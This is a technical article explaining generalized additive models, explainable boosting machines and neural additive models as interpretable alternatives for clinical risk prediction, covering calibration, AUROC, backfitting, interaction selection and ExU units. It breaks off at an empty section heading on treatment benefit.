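# Generalized and neural additive models as interpretable alternatives to black-box clinical risk prediction

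## Clinical risk prediction and the additive model

A clinical risk prediction model uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will have an event such as death in hospital. Doctors have calculated simple versions on paper for decades, but many newer versions are machine learning models too complex for anyone to work through by hand. A generalized additive model (GAM) has some of the flexibility of the newer models and keeps the simple arithmetic of the older ones. It has a separate curve for each patient feature, such as age or temperature, and adds up one value from each curve. A doctor can therefore see the whole model as a set of graphs.

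Doctors use the predicted probability to decide how to treat a patient. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, worked with the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 10.86% died. The aim was to admit patients at high risk of death and treat the others at home, which costs less and is safer for people who do not need a hospital. This decision needs a threshold, a risk above which doctors intervene. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate thresholds with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend advanced surgery when the risk is 10% or higher. Surgeons who follow that rule accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that treats a cancer. Clinicians from different countries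 proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%, reflecting different views of the harms of overtreatment and undertreatment.

The inputs come mostly from the electronic health record (EHR), which stores a patient's diagnoses, tests, drugs, visits and notes. Hospital staff keep this record to treat patients and bill for the treatment, and research is a secondary use. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes such data as "sporadic and noisy". Professional coders read the signed notes and assign diagnosis codes for billing. Nurses chart vital signs often in intensive care and much less often on a general ward. Gaps in the record can also be informative. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a heart rate of zero, which means that nobody measured it or staff assumed it was normal.

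Researchers often use MIMIC, a family of public intensive-care datasets (versions II, III and IV) from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version, which covers 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2022 and includes 94,458 intensive-care stays.

### From straight lines to curves

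Logistic regression is the usual starting point. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the products to a constant. The sum is the patient's log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the event. For example, a risk of 10% means odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of about −2.20, while a risk of 50% has log-odds of zero. The model uses log-odds because they can take any value, as a weighted sum can, whereas a probability must lie between 0 and 1. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts a sum s back to a probability.

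A weight is a slope, so each feature can push the risk in one direction only. A straight line therefore cannot fit body temperature, since severe cold and high fever are both dangerous. Point scores deal with this by dividing each measurement into bands. *APACHE II* (Knaus, Draper and colleagues, 1985) presents such a score for intensive care, based on 12 routine measurements, age and previous health. Totals run from 0 to 71, and in 5,815 admissions at 13 hospitals, a higher score was closely associated with a higher risk of death. Merck Manuals' *Acute Physiologic Assessment and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE) II Scoring System* lists the bands. A core temperature of 36 to 38.4°C scores 0 points, 39 to 40.9°C scores 3, and 41°C and above or 29.9°C and below scores 4. Age scores 0 in younger adults and rises in steps to 6 points from 75 onwards.

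MSD Manuals' *APACHE II Scoring System by Diagnosis* gives a formula for converting the total score into a risk of death. The log-odds of death are −3.517 + 0.146 × score, with adjustments for emergency surgery and the diagnosis at admission. Each point therefore multiplies the odds of death by about 1.16, and an age of 75 or more, which scores 6 points, adds 6 × 0.146 ≈ 0.88 to the log-odds.

APACHE II is thus already a sum of one step function per feature. Patients at 38.4°C and 38.5°C differ by a point, while patients at 39.0°C and 40.9°C score the same. In the pneumonia project, medical experts had divided age into ten bands and grouped the other continuous measurements similarly. When Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on those bands instead of the raw values, it distinguished patients who died from survivors slightly less well.

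A GAM lets each function take whatever shape the data support:

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so its expected value E[y] is the probability of the event. The x's are the patient's p features. Each f is a shape function, the curve for one feature, and b is a baseline that is the same for everyone. The link function g converts the expected outcome to the scale on which the contributions add. For a risk, g converts the probability to log-odds, while for an outcome such as blood pressure, it can leave the value as it is.

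The older models are special cases of this equation. If every f is a straight line, the result is logistic regression. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, add that a GAM becomes a point score when its functions are step functions with a few whole-number steps. Splines, small decision trees and small neural networks can all supply the curves, and the choice affects their shapes.

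### One patient, added up

The example below is a hypothetical patient aged 86 with pneumonia and a temperature above 41.5°C, whose other features have contributions that sum to zero. The contributions follow the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, in which age 86 contributes about +0.35 and a temperature that high contributes at least +1. The baseline corresponds to a risk of 10%.

| Term | Contribution | Running total (log-odds) | Risk |
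|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | 10% |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.85 | 14% |
| Temperature above 41.5°C | +1.00 | −0.85 | 30% |

The contributions add on the log-odds scale only. In the table, age raises the risk by about four percentage points when it is added first. If the fever were added first, it would raise the risk from 10% to 23%, and age would then raise it by seven points to the same 30%. Age contributes +0.35 in either order, which is why the graphs show log-odds. To work out what a curve means for one patient's probability, a clinician needs to know the patient's risk before that contribution is added. A contribution of +1.35 takes this patient from 10% to 30%, but it would take someone at 1% only to about 4%.

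The +0.35 is measured relative to the average contribution of age among the training patients. The equation alone does not fix this reference point, because adding 5 to every value of the age curve and subtracting 5 from the baseline gives exactly the same predictions. Modellers therefore centre each curve by subtracting its average over the training patients and adding that average to the baseline. In the pneumonia model, the age curve is at about −0.27 for patients under 50 and crosses zero, the average contribution, at about 70. If the training patients were younger and the underlying relation were the same, the curve would cross zero at a younger age.

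Centring also makes it easier to remove a suspect curve from a finished model. If an uncentred curve averages +0.40, deleting it lowers the average patient's score by 0.40, which cuts the odds by a third, and the baseline then has to be corrected. A centred curve averages zero, so deleting it changes individual scores but not the average score. The average predicted probability may still change slightly, because the conversion from log-odds to probability is not linear.

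Features sometimes interact, and a sum of single-feature curves cannot capture this. In the pneumonia data, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it is highest in the youngest. No curve for age added to a curve for cancer can reproduce both patterns. Modellers can add a pairwise term, which is a function of two features at once, and draw it as a heat map. A GAM with such terms is called a GA2M. The pneumonia model is a GA2M with 46 single-feature terms and 10 pairwise terms.

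### Glass boxes and black boxes

A GAM is a glass-box model, meaning that a person can see and follow its full computation. A black-box model, such as a deep neural network or an ensemble of a thousand decision trees, computes its prediction in a way too complex to follow directly. Rudin and colleagues also count proprietary formulas, even simple ones, as black boxes because outsiders cannot inspect them.

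Developers who use a black-box model often attach a post-hoc explanation, which a second method produces after the prediction is made. Two common methods, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each feature contributed to a given prediction. An additive model does not need these estimates, because it computes its prediction by adding up the contributions themselves, such as the +0.35 and the +1.00 in the table above.

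The distinction is somewhat less clear in large models. Caruana and colleagues also built a GA2M with more than 4,000 terms to predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. A person can check any one term, or sort the terms by how much they affect a single patient's predicted risk, but nobody is likely to study them all.

### How to test a risk model

The most common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, the AUROC was 0.91. So if each woman with a malignant tumour were paired with each woman without one, the woman with the malignant tumour would have the higher estimated risk in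 about 91 of every 100 pairs.

The AUROC depends only on the ranking of the predicted risks, not their size. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUROC, although even a woman almost certain to have cancer would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

The AUROC also does not depend on how common the event is, and researchers disagree on whether that is a fault. Suppose that at some threshold a model flags 90% of the patients who will have the event and 10% of those who will not. If 500 patients in 1,000 have the event, the model flags 450 of them and 50 others. If only 10 in 1,000 have it, the model flags 9 of them and 99 others. Precision, the share of flagged patients who have the event, falls from 90% to about 8%. Recall, the share of patients with the event whom the model flags, is 90% in both cases. The area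 under the precision-recall curve summarises both quantities over all thresholds. A random ranking scores roughly the frequency of the event on this measure, compared with 0.5 on the AUROC.

*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a 2026 review, recommends reporting the area under the precision-recall curve alongside the AUROC when the outcome is rare. Van Calster and colleagues advise against relying on the precision-recall area because it ignores true negatives and changes with the frequency of the event. Their second objection is decisive when comparing hospitals with different event rates. It has less force when comparing two models on the same test patients, where the area can still show how many false alarms accompany each true one.

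Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% will have the event. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on 2 million patients. QRISK2 had an AUROC of 0.771 and was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham had an AUROC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. A hospital that chose the model with the higher AUROC would therefore have used NICE Framingham and treated nearly twice as many men.

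All these figures depend on the patients used to measure them. Internal validation tests a model on patients from the same population as the training data. External validation uses patients from another place or period, and models often do worse there. ClinCalc's *APACHE II Calculator* reports an AUROC of 0.863 from the original APACHE II study, but this was measured on the same patients used to build the score, so it is weak evidence of how the score performs at other hospitals. In *Calibration*, Van Calster and colleagues also discuss a logistic model for coronary artery disease developed on 5,677 patients at 18 centres. In 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its predicted risks were too high overall and too extreme. A first correction in such cases is to change the constant in the equation, which is b in a GAM, but the researchers in Innsbruck re-estimated all the weights.

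### The two positions

Rudin and colleagues argue that for high-stakes decisions, developers should use a glass-box model whenever they can, rather than a black box with an explanation attached. People who can see how a model calculates risk can find faults in the model and its data, such as the pattern in the pneumonia records that makes asthma appear to lower the risk of death. They can also make a better-informed decision not to trust the model.

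The opposing position is to use whichever model performs best in testing, and its adherents can point to demanding standards for those tests. *Beyond AUC*, a 2026 review for cancer clinicians, opposes clinical use of a model that has a high AUROC but poor calibration and no net benefit. Net benefit counts the patients a model correctly flags and subtracts the false alarms, weighted by the harm that the risk threshold implies. At a threshold of 10%, each false alarm counts one ninth as much as a correctly flagged patient. Testers can apply all of these measures to a GAM or a deep network without examining how either works internally.

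The two sides disagree on four points. The first is accuracy. Rudin and colleagues argue that most algorithms perform about equally well on tables of meaningful features, but they grant neural networks an advantage on raw data such as images and text, and hospitals have both kinds of data. The second is whether the curves reflect the patients or the fitting algorithm, since splines and boosted trees produced visibly different age curves from the same pneumonia data. The third is causation, because a curve describes outcomes under past care, whereas a doctor wants to know what will happen under a new decision. Good test results do not settle this, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can keep good discrimination or calibration in use and still harm the patients whose treatment it guides. Finally, the benefit of an interpretable model depends on whether clinicians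 and developers read its curves correctly.

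## Fitting the curves with splines and boosted trees

An algorithm has to estimate a GAM's curves from patient records. It has to determine how closely each curve follows the data and how to divide the effect on predicted risk among features that vary together. Statisticians developed a method in the 1980s that smooths one curve at a time. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a newer kind of GAM, builds its curves from thousands of small decision trees.

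### Smoothing a single curve

*Generalized Additive Models* (Hastie and Tibshirani, 1986) introduced this class of models. Hastie and Tibshirani estimated each curve with a scatterplot smoother, a method that draws a smooth line through a cloud of points. For each patient, their smoother fits a straight line to the patients with the nearest values of the feature, and the height of that line at the patient's own value becomes a point on the curve. If each neighbourhood contains only one patient, the curve passes through every data point, including the noise, and if it contains everyone, the curve is a straight line. They chose the neighbourhood size by cross-validation, predicting each patient's outcome from the other patients and comparing the errors for different sizes. They preferred a larger neighbourhood, and so a smoother curve, if it raised the error by less than 1%.

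A smoothing spline makes the same trade-off with a formula. For a numeric outcome y and a feature x, it is the curve f that minimises

Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ ∫ f″(x)² dx

The sum measures how far the curve is from the data. The integral is a roughness penalty that adds up the square of the curvature f″, which is zero for a straight line and large for a curve that wiggles. λ controls how heavily roughness is penalized. At λ = 0 the curve can pass through every point, and as λ grows it approaches the ordinary regression line. The best curve is always a cubic spline, a chain of cubic polynomials whose height, slope and curvature match at the joins, called knots.

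Software often limits the number of knots to save time. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) allowed at most 50 knots per curve and chose the penalty by a form of cross-validation. More knots made the larger datasets impractical to fit and did not improve results on the smaller ones.

### Backfitting

Few patients are similar in every feature at once, so a smoother that averages only over such patients has little data to use. If patients are spread evenly, a window covering a tenth of the range of one feature contains a tenth of them, but a window that narrow in each of five features contains about one in 100,000. An additive model avoids this problem because it smooths along one feature at a time.

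Backfitting, which Hastie and Tibshirani credit to Friedman and Stuetzle (1981), does this as follows:

1. Set the baseline b to the average outcome and every curve to zero.
2. For feature j, subtract the baseline and all the other curves from each patient's outcome. The remainder is the partial residual, rⱼ = y − b − Σₖ≠ⱼ fₖ(xₖ).
3. Smooth the partial residuals against feature j, centre the result, and use it as the new fⱼ.
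4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every feature, and keep going round until the total squared error stops falling.

If the other curves were already correct, the partial residual would be feature j's own effect plus noise. They are wrong at first, so the algorithm needs several rounds. For example, the first curve for age also includes some of the effect of the diseases that accumulate with age. When the algorithm later fits a curve for the number of diseases, that effect can move to the new curve. If the smoother is a straight line, backfitting gives the same result as ordinary multiple regression.

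The total prediction is more stable than the individual curves. When functions of the other features can nearly reproduce one feature's curve, a condition called concurvity, different sets of curves give almost the same predictions. Hastie and Tibshirani warned that concurvity might hinder interpretation even more than correlation does in linear regression, though it matters less to someone who only wants predictions.

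A risk model needs one more step, because each patient's outcome is 0 or 1 and the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite. Hastie and Tibshirani's local scoring procedure replaces the outcome with a working value:

z = s + (y − p) / (p(1 − p))

Here s is the patient's current log-odds and p the corresponding probability. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% has s = −2.20. If this patient dies, the working value z is −2.20 + 0.9/0.09 = 7.80, and if the patient survives, z is −3.31. When 10% of such patients die, their working values average −2.20 and the prediction does not change. The procedure backfits the curves to z, weighting each patient by p(1 − p), then recalculates p and repeats.

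Hastie and Tibshirani fitted an additive model to data on 306 women who had surgery for breast cancer at a Chicago hospital between 1958 and 1970. The model related five-year survival to age, year of operation and the number of lymph nodes containing cancer. They measured fit by deviance, where lower is better. Logistic regression had a deviance of 328.75 with 4 parameters, and the additive model had 308.22 with the equivalent of 8. Another team had studied plots of the same data and chosen a 7-parameter formula that included the product of age and year, and its deviance was 302.30. The additive model came close to this without anyone having to work out a formula from plots, but it had no term for age and year together. All these deviances come from the patients used for fitting, so they don't measure how well the models would predict survival in other patients.

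### How an explainable boosting machine learns

InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* describes the EBM as a GAM that uses boosting, a technique that adds up many weak models, each fitted to the errors of those before it. InterpretML is the open-source package that most users train EBMs with. The standard algorithm runs as follows:

1. **Binning.** Sort each feature's values into bins that contain roughly equal numbers of patients.
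2. **A tiny tree.** Take one feature and fit a very small decision tree to the current errors. A tree with two leaves makes a single cut, such as age below 75 or not.
3. **A small step.** Multiply the tree's output by a small learning rate and add it to that feature's curve.
4. **Cycling.** Do the same for the next feature, return to the first after the last, and stop when the error on held-out patients no longer improves.
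5. **Bagging.** Repeat the whole process on different random selections of patients, and average the curves.

Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) used 256 bins in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* and found that binning rarely hurt accuracy but saved a great deal of time and memory. InterpretML's documentation for *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the version for numeric outcomes, lists a maximum of 1,024 bins, a learning rate of 0.04 and trees with two leaves. By default, missing values get their own leaf, so the algorithm does not have to treat an unmeasured heart rate as a low one.

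Each tree changes the curve only slightly. Suppose that 10% of patients die overall, and that a third are 75 or older, of whom 16% die, compared with 7% of the rest. Every prediction starts at 10%. The average error in the older group is 0.06, or roughly 0.06/(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.67 on the log-odds scale. With a learning rate of 0.04, the first tree adds 0.027 to the age curve from 75 upwards and subtracts 0.013 below. The older group's log-odds should be 0.54 above the baseline, so the first tree covers about a twentieth of the distance. Later trees split at other ages, and after hundreds of rounds the small steps form a detailed curve.

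Bagging also produces error bars. Each selection of patients gives a complete set of curves, and the spread between them shows how much a curve depends on which patients were included. Caruana and colleagues used 100 rounds of bagging for the pneumonia model and drew bars of one standard deviation on either side. They called these pseudo-error bars because bagging tends to understate the true uncertainty, but the bars are still useful. For example, the pneumonia curve for the number of other diseases rises steeply above six, but its bars are wide enough that the risk could be roughly flat from three diseases to eight.

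Averaging several additive models produces another additive model, since the average of several age curves is also an age curve, whereas averaging decision trees produces a black-box forest. The software can therefore store the finished model as one lookup table per feature, with a contribution for each bin. The result resembles an APACHE II score, except that each measurement may have hundreds of bands and the algorithm sets the points.

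### Correlated features

Cycling through the features with a small learning rate matters most when features overlap, because it makes their order almost irrelevant. Suppose two blood tests carry exactly the same information and together should contribute 1 unit of log-odds. With a learning rate of 0.04, the first test's curve gains 0.04, the second gains 4% of the remaining 0.96, and they keep alternating until the first has 0.51 and the second has 0.49. With a learning rate of 1, the first curve would gain the whole unit and the second would stay flat.

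A greedy algorithm instead picks whichever feature reduces the error most at each step. If one of the two tests is slightly more precise, the algorithm picks it first and keeps picking it until another feature would reduce the error more. By then the less precise test has almost nothing to add. Chang and colleagues built a greedy version of the EBM to compare with the cycling one, and say it is likely to give little or no weight to a feature when stronger, correlated features already carry its signal. The two versions can predict about equally well while their curves look quite different.

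Hospital data contain many correlated features. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) had to summarise each repeated measurement because an EBM cannot take a time series as input. They used the median, spread, minimum, maximum and trend over three time windows, which gave 15 features for one vital sign. A cycling algorithm would tend to spread that vital sign's effect over many small curves, and a clinician looking at only one could underestimate the vital sign's importance. A greedy algorithm would show a larger effect in fewer curves, but a flat curve would not mean that the feature was unrelated to the outcome.

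Current EBMs mix greedy boosting steps with cyclic ones by default. InterpretML introduced this default in version 0.5.1 (February 2024), along with initial smoothing rounds that set the basic shape of each curve. The documented ratio is ten greedy steps to each cyclic one. According to InterpretML, the change can improve accuracy but may alter the curves, and users who want something close to the older behaviour can set the ratio to zero. The setting is therefore worth checking for anyone who relies on an EBM to spread credit evenly.

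### Adding pairs of features

A sum of single-feature curves misses interactions, however well an algorithm fits each curve. In a hypothetical example, two drugs are harmless separately but dangerous together. The log-odds of a bad reaction are −3 for patients who take neither drug, only the first or only the second, and −1 for patients who take both. The table shows the least-squares additive fit to these four values, with the four groups weighted equally.

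| Drugs taken | True log-odds | Additive fit | Left over | True risk | Fitted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | −3.5 | +0.5 | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| A only | −3 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| B only | −3 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| Both | −1 | −1.5 | +0.5 | 27% | 18% |

The average of the four values is −2.5, and each drug appears to add 1 to the log-odds. The model therefore overstates the risk of each drug alone and estimates the risk of the combination at 18%, when the true risk is 27%. Fitting a logistic model by maximum likelihood would do somewhat better, giving about 24% for both drugs if the groups were the same size, but no additive model can match all four values.

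A pairwise term corrects the fit by adding one value for each combination, here the four numbers in the "left over" column, to give the true log-odds exactly. A baseline of −3, flat curves for both drugs and a pairwise term of +2 for patients who take both would give the same predictions. Neither drug seems harmful by itself in that version, whereas both curves rise in the first. A reader of a GA2M therefore has to look at a feature's curve and its heat maps together.

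### Choosing the pairs with FAST

The pneumonia data have 46 features and thus 1,035 possible pairs, too many to inspect as heat maps. Caruana and colleagues used cross-validation to decide how many pairs to include, and kept 10. They needed a way to rank all 1,035 to find the best candidates.

The thorough approach would be to fit a full term for every pair, add the best one, refit the model and start again. This takes far too long on large datasets. Lou and colleagues devised a shortcut named FAST:

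1. Fit all the single-feature curves and calculate each patient's residual, the part of the outcome they leave unexplained.
2. For a pair of features, make one cut in each, which divides the patients into four groups.
3. Predict the average residual in each group and measure the squared error that remains.
4. Try every combination of cuts, and score the pair by its lowest error.
5. Rank the pairs by their scores.

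In the drug example, the four groups are the four rows of the table, and their averages remove all the error. A cut on drug A alone would not reduce the error, because the residuals +0.5 and −0.5 cancel out both among patients who take it and among those who do not. The same is true in general once the single-feature curves have converged, so FAST has to cut both features at once. It is quick because it stores running totals over the bins and can score a new pair of cuts without going back to the patient data.

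Caruana (2020) outlines the rest of the procedure in a lecture. The software freezes the single-feature curves, takes as many of the top-ranked pairs as the user asks for, and uses boosting to fit them in turn to the residuals. Freezing saves time and keeps as much of the effect as possible in the single-feature curves.

Lou and colleagues tested FAST on artificial data with known interactions. With 10,000 data points and 11 true pairs, it ranked ten of them at the top and missed one weak pair. FAST took about 10 seconds, while the most accurate competing method took almost a week. The ranking was much less reliable with many features. With 100 features (4,950 pairs), FAST needed a million data points or more to reach an average precision above 0.7, where 1 means that every true pair ranks above every false one. The pneumonia model had 9,847 training patients for its 1,035 pairs, so the ten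 pairs it includes are reasonable candidates but may not be the ten strongest interactions.

Correlation causes errors here too. If feature 1 interacts with feature 2, and feature 6 closely follows feature 1, then features 2 and 6 will also seem to interact. FAST can select this false pair because it examines each pair separately. When Lou and colleagues set the correlation to 0.95, the weight of the false term fell quickly as boosting continued, because the true pair was also in the model and fit the same residuals better. This correction depends on FAST also selecting the true pair. On ten real datasets, none of them clinical, adding pairs brought the average error close to that of random forests.

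### Asking a foundation model for interactions

*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes TabDistill, a different way to choose feature interactions. It uses TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, meaning a large network pretrained on many tables that can make predictions on a new table with little or no further training. TabPFN's developers trained it entirely on artificial tables.

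TabDistill gives the dataset to TabPFN, a black-box model. For each row, a second method, SPEX, hides different combinations of features, measures how TabPFN's prediction changes, and estimates which features interact. TabDistill counts how often each interaction appears across the rows and passes the most frequent ones to an EBM. TabPFN therefore helps choose the terms, but the EBM alone makes the final predictions.

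Jia and colleagues compared nine methods on 79 datasets, 35 with numeric outcomes and 44 with categorical ones, each with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than 10 features. They ranked the methods by how well the resulting EBMs predicted outcomes when allowed between one and eight interactions. With one interaction, TabDistill had an average AUROC rank of 2.80 and FAST 4.05, where lower is better. The gap mostly narrowed with more interactions, and FAST was ahead at five (4.00 against 4.11) and six (3.66 against 4.00). On plain accuracy and on error for numeric outcomes, TabDistill ranked ahead of FAST at every number of interactions.

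These ranks do not show how large the differences were, and seven of the nine methods were variants of TabDistill, so FAST could fall several places by performing only slightly worse. In a case study of used-car prices, the average error was 536 with TabDistill and 540 with FAST, a difference of less than 1%. The datasets were also easy in one respect, since nine features form only 36 pairs. Hospital datasets often have far more features. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their method often requires a lot of computation on large datasets and can pass on spurious interactions from the foundation model.

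TabDistill can also select groups of three or more features, whereas FAST considers only pairs. This may explain some of TabDistill's advantage, but it makes the model harder to read because a term for three features does not fit on one heat map. InterpretML has supported such terms since 2022, but according to its release notes, collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*, they "lose exact global interpretability". A user can still see exactly what such a term contributes for one patient. But FAST's restriction to pairs is an advantage for a model that doctors are supposed to inspect as a whole.

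### The current software

InterpretML is still under active development. As of July 2026, the latest release listed in piwheels' *interpret-core* was version 0.7.8, from 17 March 2026. Version 0.7.7, released three days earlier, made predictions faster, especially for single cases (NewReleases, *github interpretml/interpret v0.7.7*, 2026). *Package {interpret}* (Jenkins, 2026) documents a separate version for the statistical language R. AutoGluon, a toolkit for training many kinds of model, also includes the EBM.

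InterpretML's default settings for EBMs have changed enough that "an EBM with default settings" can mean quite different models. Before January 2021, the default model had no pairwise terms. The default then became ten pairs, and by early 2025 the documentation for numeric outcomes gave 0.9 pairs per feature, or about 41 pairs for a dataset with 46 features. The default rose again in June 2025. A hospital that wants its doctors to check every graph may prefer to set a lower limit, and a study that reports an EBM's curves should state the software version and settings.

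## Fitting the curves with neural networks

A neural additive model (NAM) is a GAM in which a separate small neural network computes each shape function. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) introduced the NAM and found it about as accurate as an EBM. Its main advantage is that developers can build it into a larger model and train all the parts together, which is difficult with boosted trees.

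### One network per feature

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. A unit multiplies its input by a weight, adds a constant and applies a fixed function, usually the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The graph of a first-layer unit's output against its input is flat on one side of some point and a sloping line on the other. The sum of enough of these bent lines can approximate any continuous curve.

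In a NAM, the network for age receives only the patient's age and returns one number, the contribution of age to the log-odds. The model then adds up the contributions like any other GAM. The standard network has layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, which makes 6,401 adjustable numbers for a single curve. People can't interpret those numbers directly, but a NAM is still a glass-box model because each network has one input and one output, so a graph can show exactly what the network computes.

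Backfitting and boosting work on one curve at a time, whereas a NAM adjusts all its networks together:

1. Take a batch of 1,024 patients and calculate their predicted risks.
2. Calculate the loss, which is −log(p) for a patient who died and −log(1 − p) for one who survived.
3. Use backpropagation, an application of the chain rule of calculus, to work out how a small change in each weight would change the loss.
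4. Move every weight in every network a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Repeat with the next batch until the loss on held-out patients no longer improves.

For any one patient, the loss changes at the same rate, p − y, with respect to each feature's contribution. If a patient with a predicted risk of 10% dies, the rate is −0.9 for age, temperature and every other feature, so training raises each network's curve at that patient's value. Two networks with identical inputs will therefore split an effect between them, in proportions that depend partly on their random starting weights.

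The idea of one network per feature is older than deep learning. Agarwal and colleagues describe a 1999 design, the generalized additive neural network, in which a person had to study plots to decide whether to add or remove units before each new round of training. These networks typically had only one unit per feature.

### Curves with sharp jumps

Some risk curves in real data have jumps. In the MIMIC-II intensive-care data, risk drops suddenly where a measure of blood oxygenation equals 332. This happens because 332 is the average, which researchers had used to fill in missing values, and the untested patients were mostly healthier in this respect.

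Agarwal and colleagues used an artificial dataset to test whether ReLU networks could fit jumps. They gave each of 100 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1 a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9, then drew 100 outcomes at each value. A close fit therefore has to jump up or down at almost every step. After 10,000 passes through the data, a network of 1,024 ReLU units still produced a fairly smooth curve, and so did a network with three layers. Fitting noise like this is undesirable in practice, but a network that cannot do it may also miss real jumps. The networks were large enough to fit the points, so the problem was in training them. It disappeared when each training step used all the data instead of a small batch.

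Neighbouring values in this test are about 0.02 apart, so a unit that rises by 1 between them needs a slope of about 50. Training changes weights in small steps and rarely produces slopes that steep. A steep ReLU unit also keeps rising after the jump, and other units have to cancel it out. Agarwal and colleagues therefore designed the exp-centred (ExU) unit:

h(x) = f(e^w × (x − b))

Here b sets where the unit starts to rise, and the slope is e^w instead of w, so a slope of 50 requires a w of only 3.9. Training starts with w around 3 to 4, which gives slopes of about 20 to 55, so the initial curve is already jagged. The function f is a ReLU with a cap. If the cap is 1, a unit with a slope of 50 rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.02 and then stays flat, so training can adjust one jump without disturbing the rest of the curve much. Networks with ExU units fitted the artificial data far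 better.

Kim, Choi and Kim (2022) criticise this design in *Higher-order Neural Additive Models*. Because e^w is always positive, an ExU unit outputs zero for every value below b, and patients in that range have no influence on the unit's weights. If b is zero, the unit cannot learn from any negative value. However, their proof leaves out b, which training can move below zero, and a negative weight in a later layer can turn a rising unit into a falling one. The network can therefore still represent the same curves, but it is harder to train.

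Kim and colleagues replace e^w with e^w − e^(−w), which can be negative, and call the result ExpDive. On artificial data, a network with ExU units trained poorly for negative inputs, and one with ExpDive units produced sharper jumps. The benefit was small on six real datasets. On MIMIC-IV, the AUROC was 0.823 with either unit. The clearest gain was on California house prices, where the share of variance explained rose from 0.782 to 0.797.

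ExU units are not always the better choice. In the original work, Agarwal and colleagues used them for two of the five datasets whose final settings they list, and ordinary ReLU units for the other three. On MIMIC-II, both kinds gave almost the same accuracy, but the ExU curves were visibly more jagged. A doctor could therefore see quite different graphs depending on a technical choice that hardly affects the predictions.

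### Preventing overfitting

Most real curves are smooth with a few jumps, but ExU units can easily produce too many jumps. Agarwal and colleagues used four methods to limit them. The table shows the settings they chose for MIMIC-II.

| Method | What it does | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Switches off a random share of the units in each network during training | 20% |
| Weight decay | Adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss | 0.000096 |
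| Output penalty | Adds a penalty on the squared contributions, which keeps a curve near zero unless the data support it | 0.3 |
| Feature dropout | Switches off whole feature networks at random during training | 0 |

Feature dropout is meant to spread credit among correlated features, because the model cannot rely on a network that may be switched off. Agarwal and colleagues chose the dropout rate by predictive performance, and the best rate was zero for four of the five datasets. However, predictive performance may hardly change when credit moves from one correlated feature to another, so it is a poor way to decide whether the curves need feature dropout. Some later methods penalise concurvity directly.

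They also trained 20 NAMs on different splits of the data and averaged them. As with bagged EBMs, the average is still an additive model. Drawing the 20 versions of a curve as thin lines on one graph shows where they agree and where they diverge, often because there are few patients there. *NODE-GAM* (Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, 2021) reports that averaging raised the AUROC on MIMIC-II from 0.824 to 0.830. Averaging helped networks with ExU units much more than those with ordinary units, since ExU curves vary more from one training run to the next.

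### Predicting several outcomes

A hospital may want to predict several related outcomes, such as death and kidney failure. A multitask NAM has several small networks for each feature, and the feature's curve for each outcome is a weighted sum of their outputs. The weights and the networks are trained together. The reader still needs to look at only one curve per feature for each outcome. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) describes the same kind of weighted sum for models that choose among several classes, such as possible diagnoses.

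When outcomes share networks, the data on one can help fit the curves for another. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on six artificial outcomes that depended on the same three features, with only one feature's curve differing between outcomes. With 2,500 training examples, the average squared error was 1.083 for separate NAMs and 0.712 for the multitask NAM. Random noise accounts for about 0.69 of each figure, so the multitask model had recovered the curves almost completely.

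This was a favourable case, because the outcomes had two curves exactly in common. The gain was much smaller on real reoffending data, with women and men as separate outcomes. The AUROC for women, who made up 19% of the data, rose from 0.716 to 0.723, well within the variation between test splits. However, the curves showed that the severity of the charge was almost twice as important for women as for men, a difference the single model did not show.

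### A model of treatment benefit

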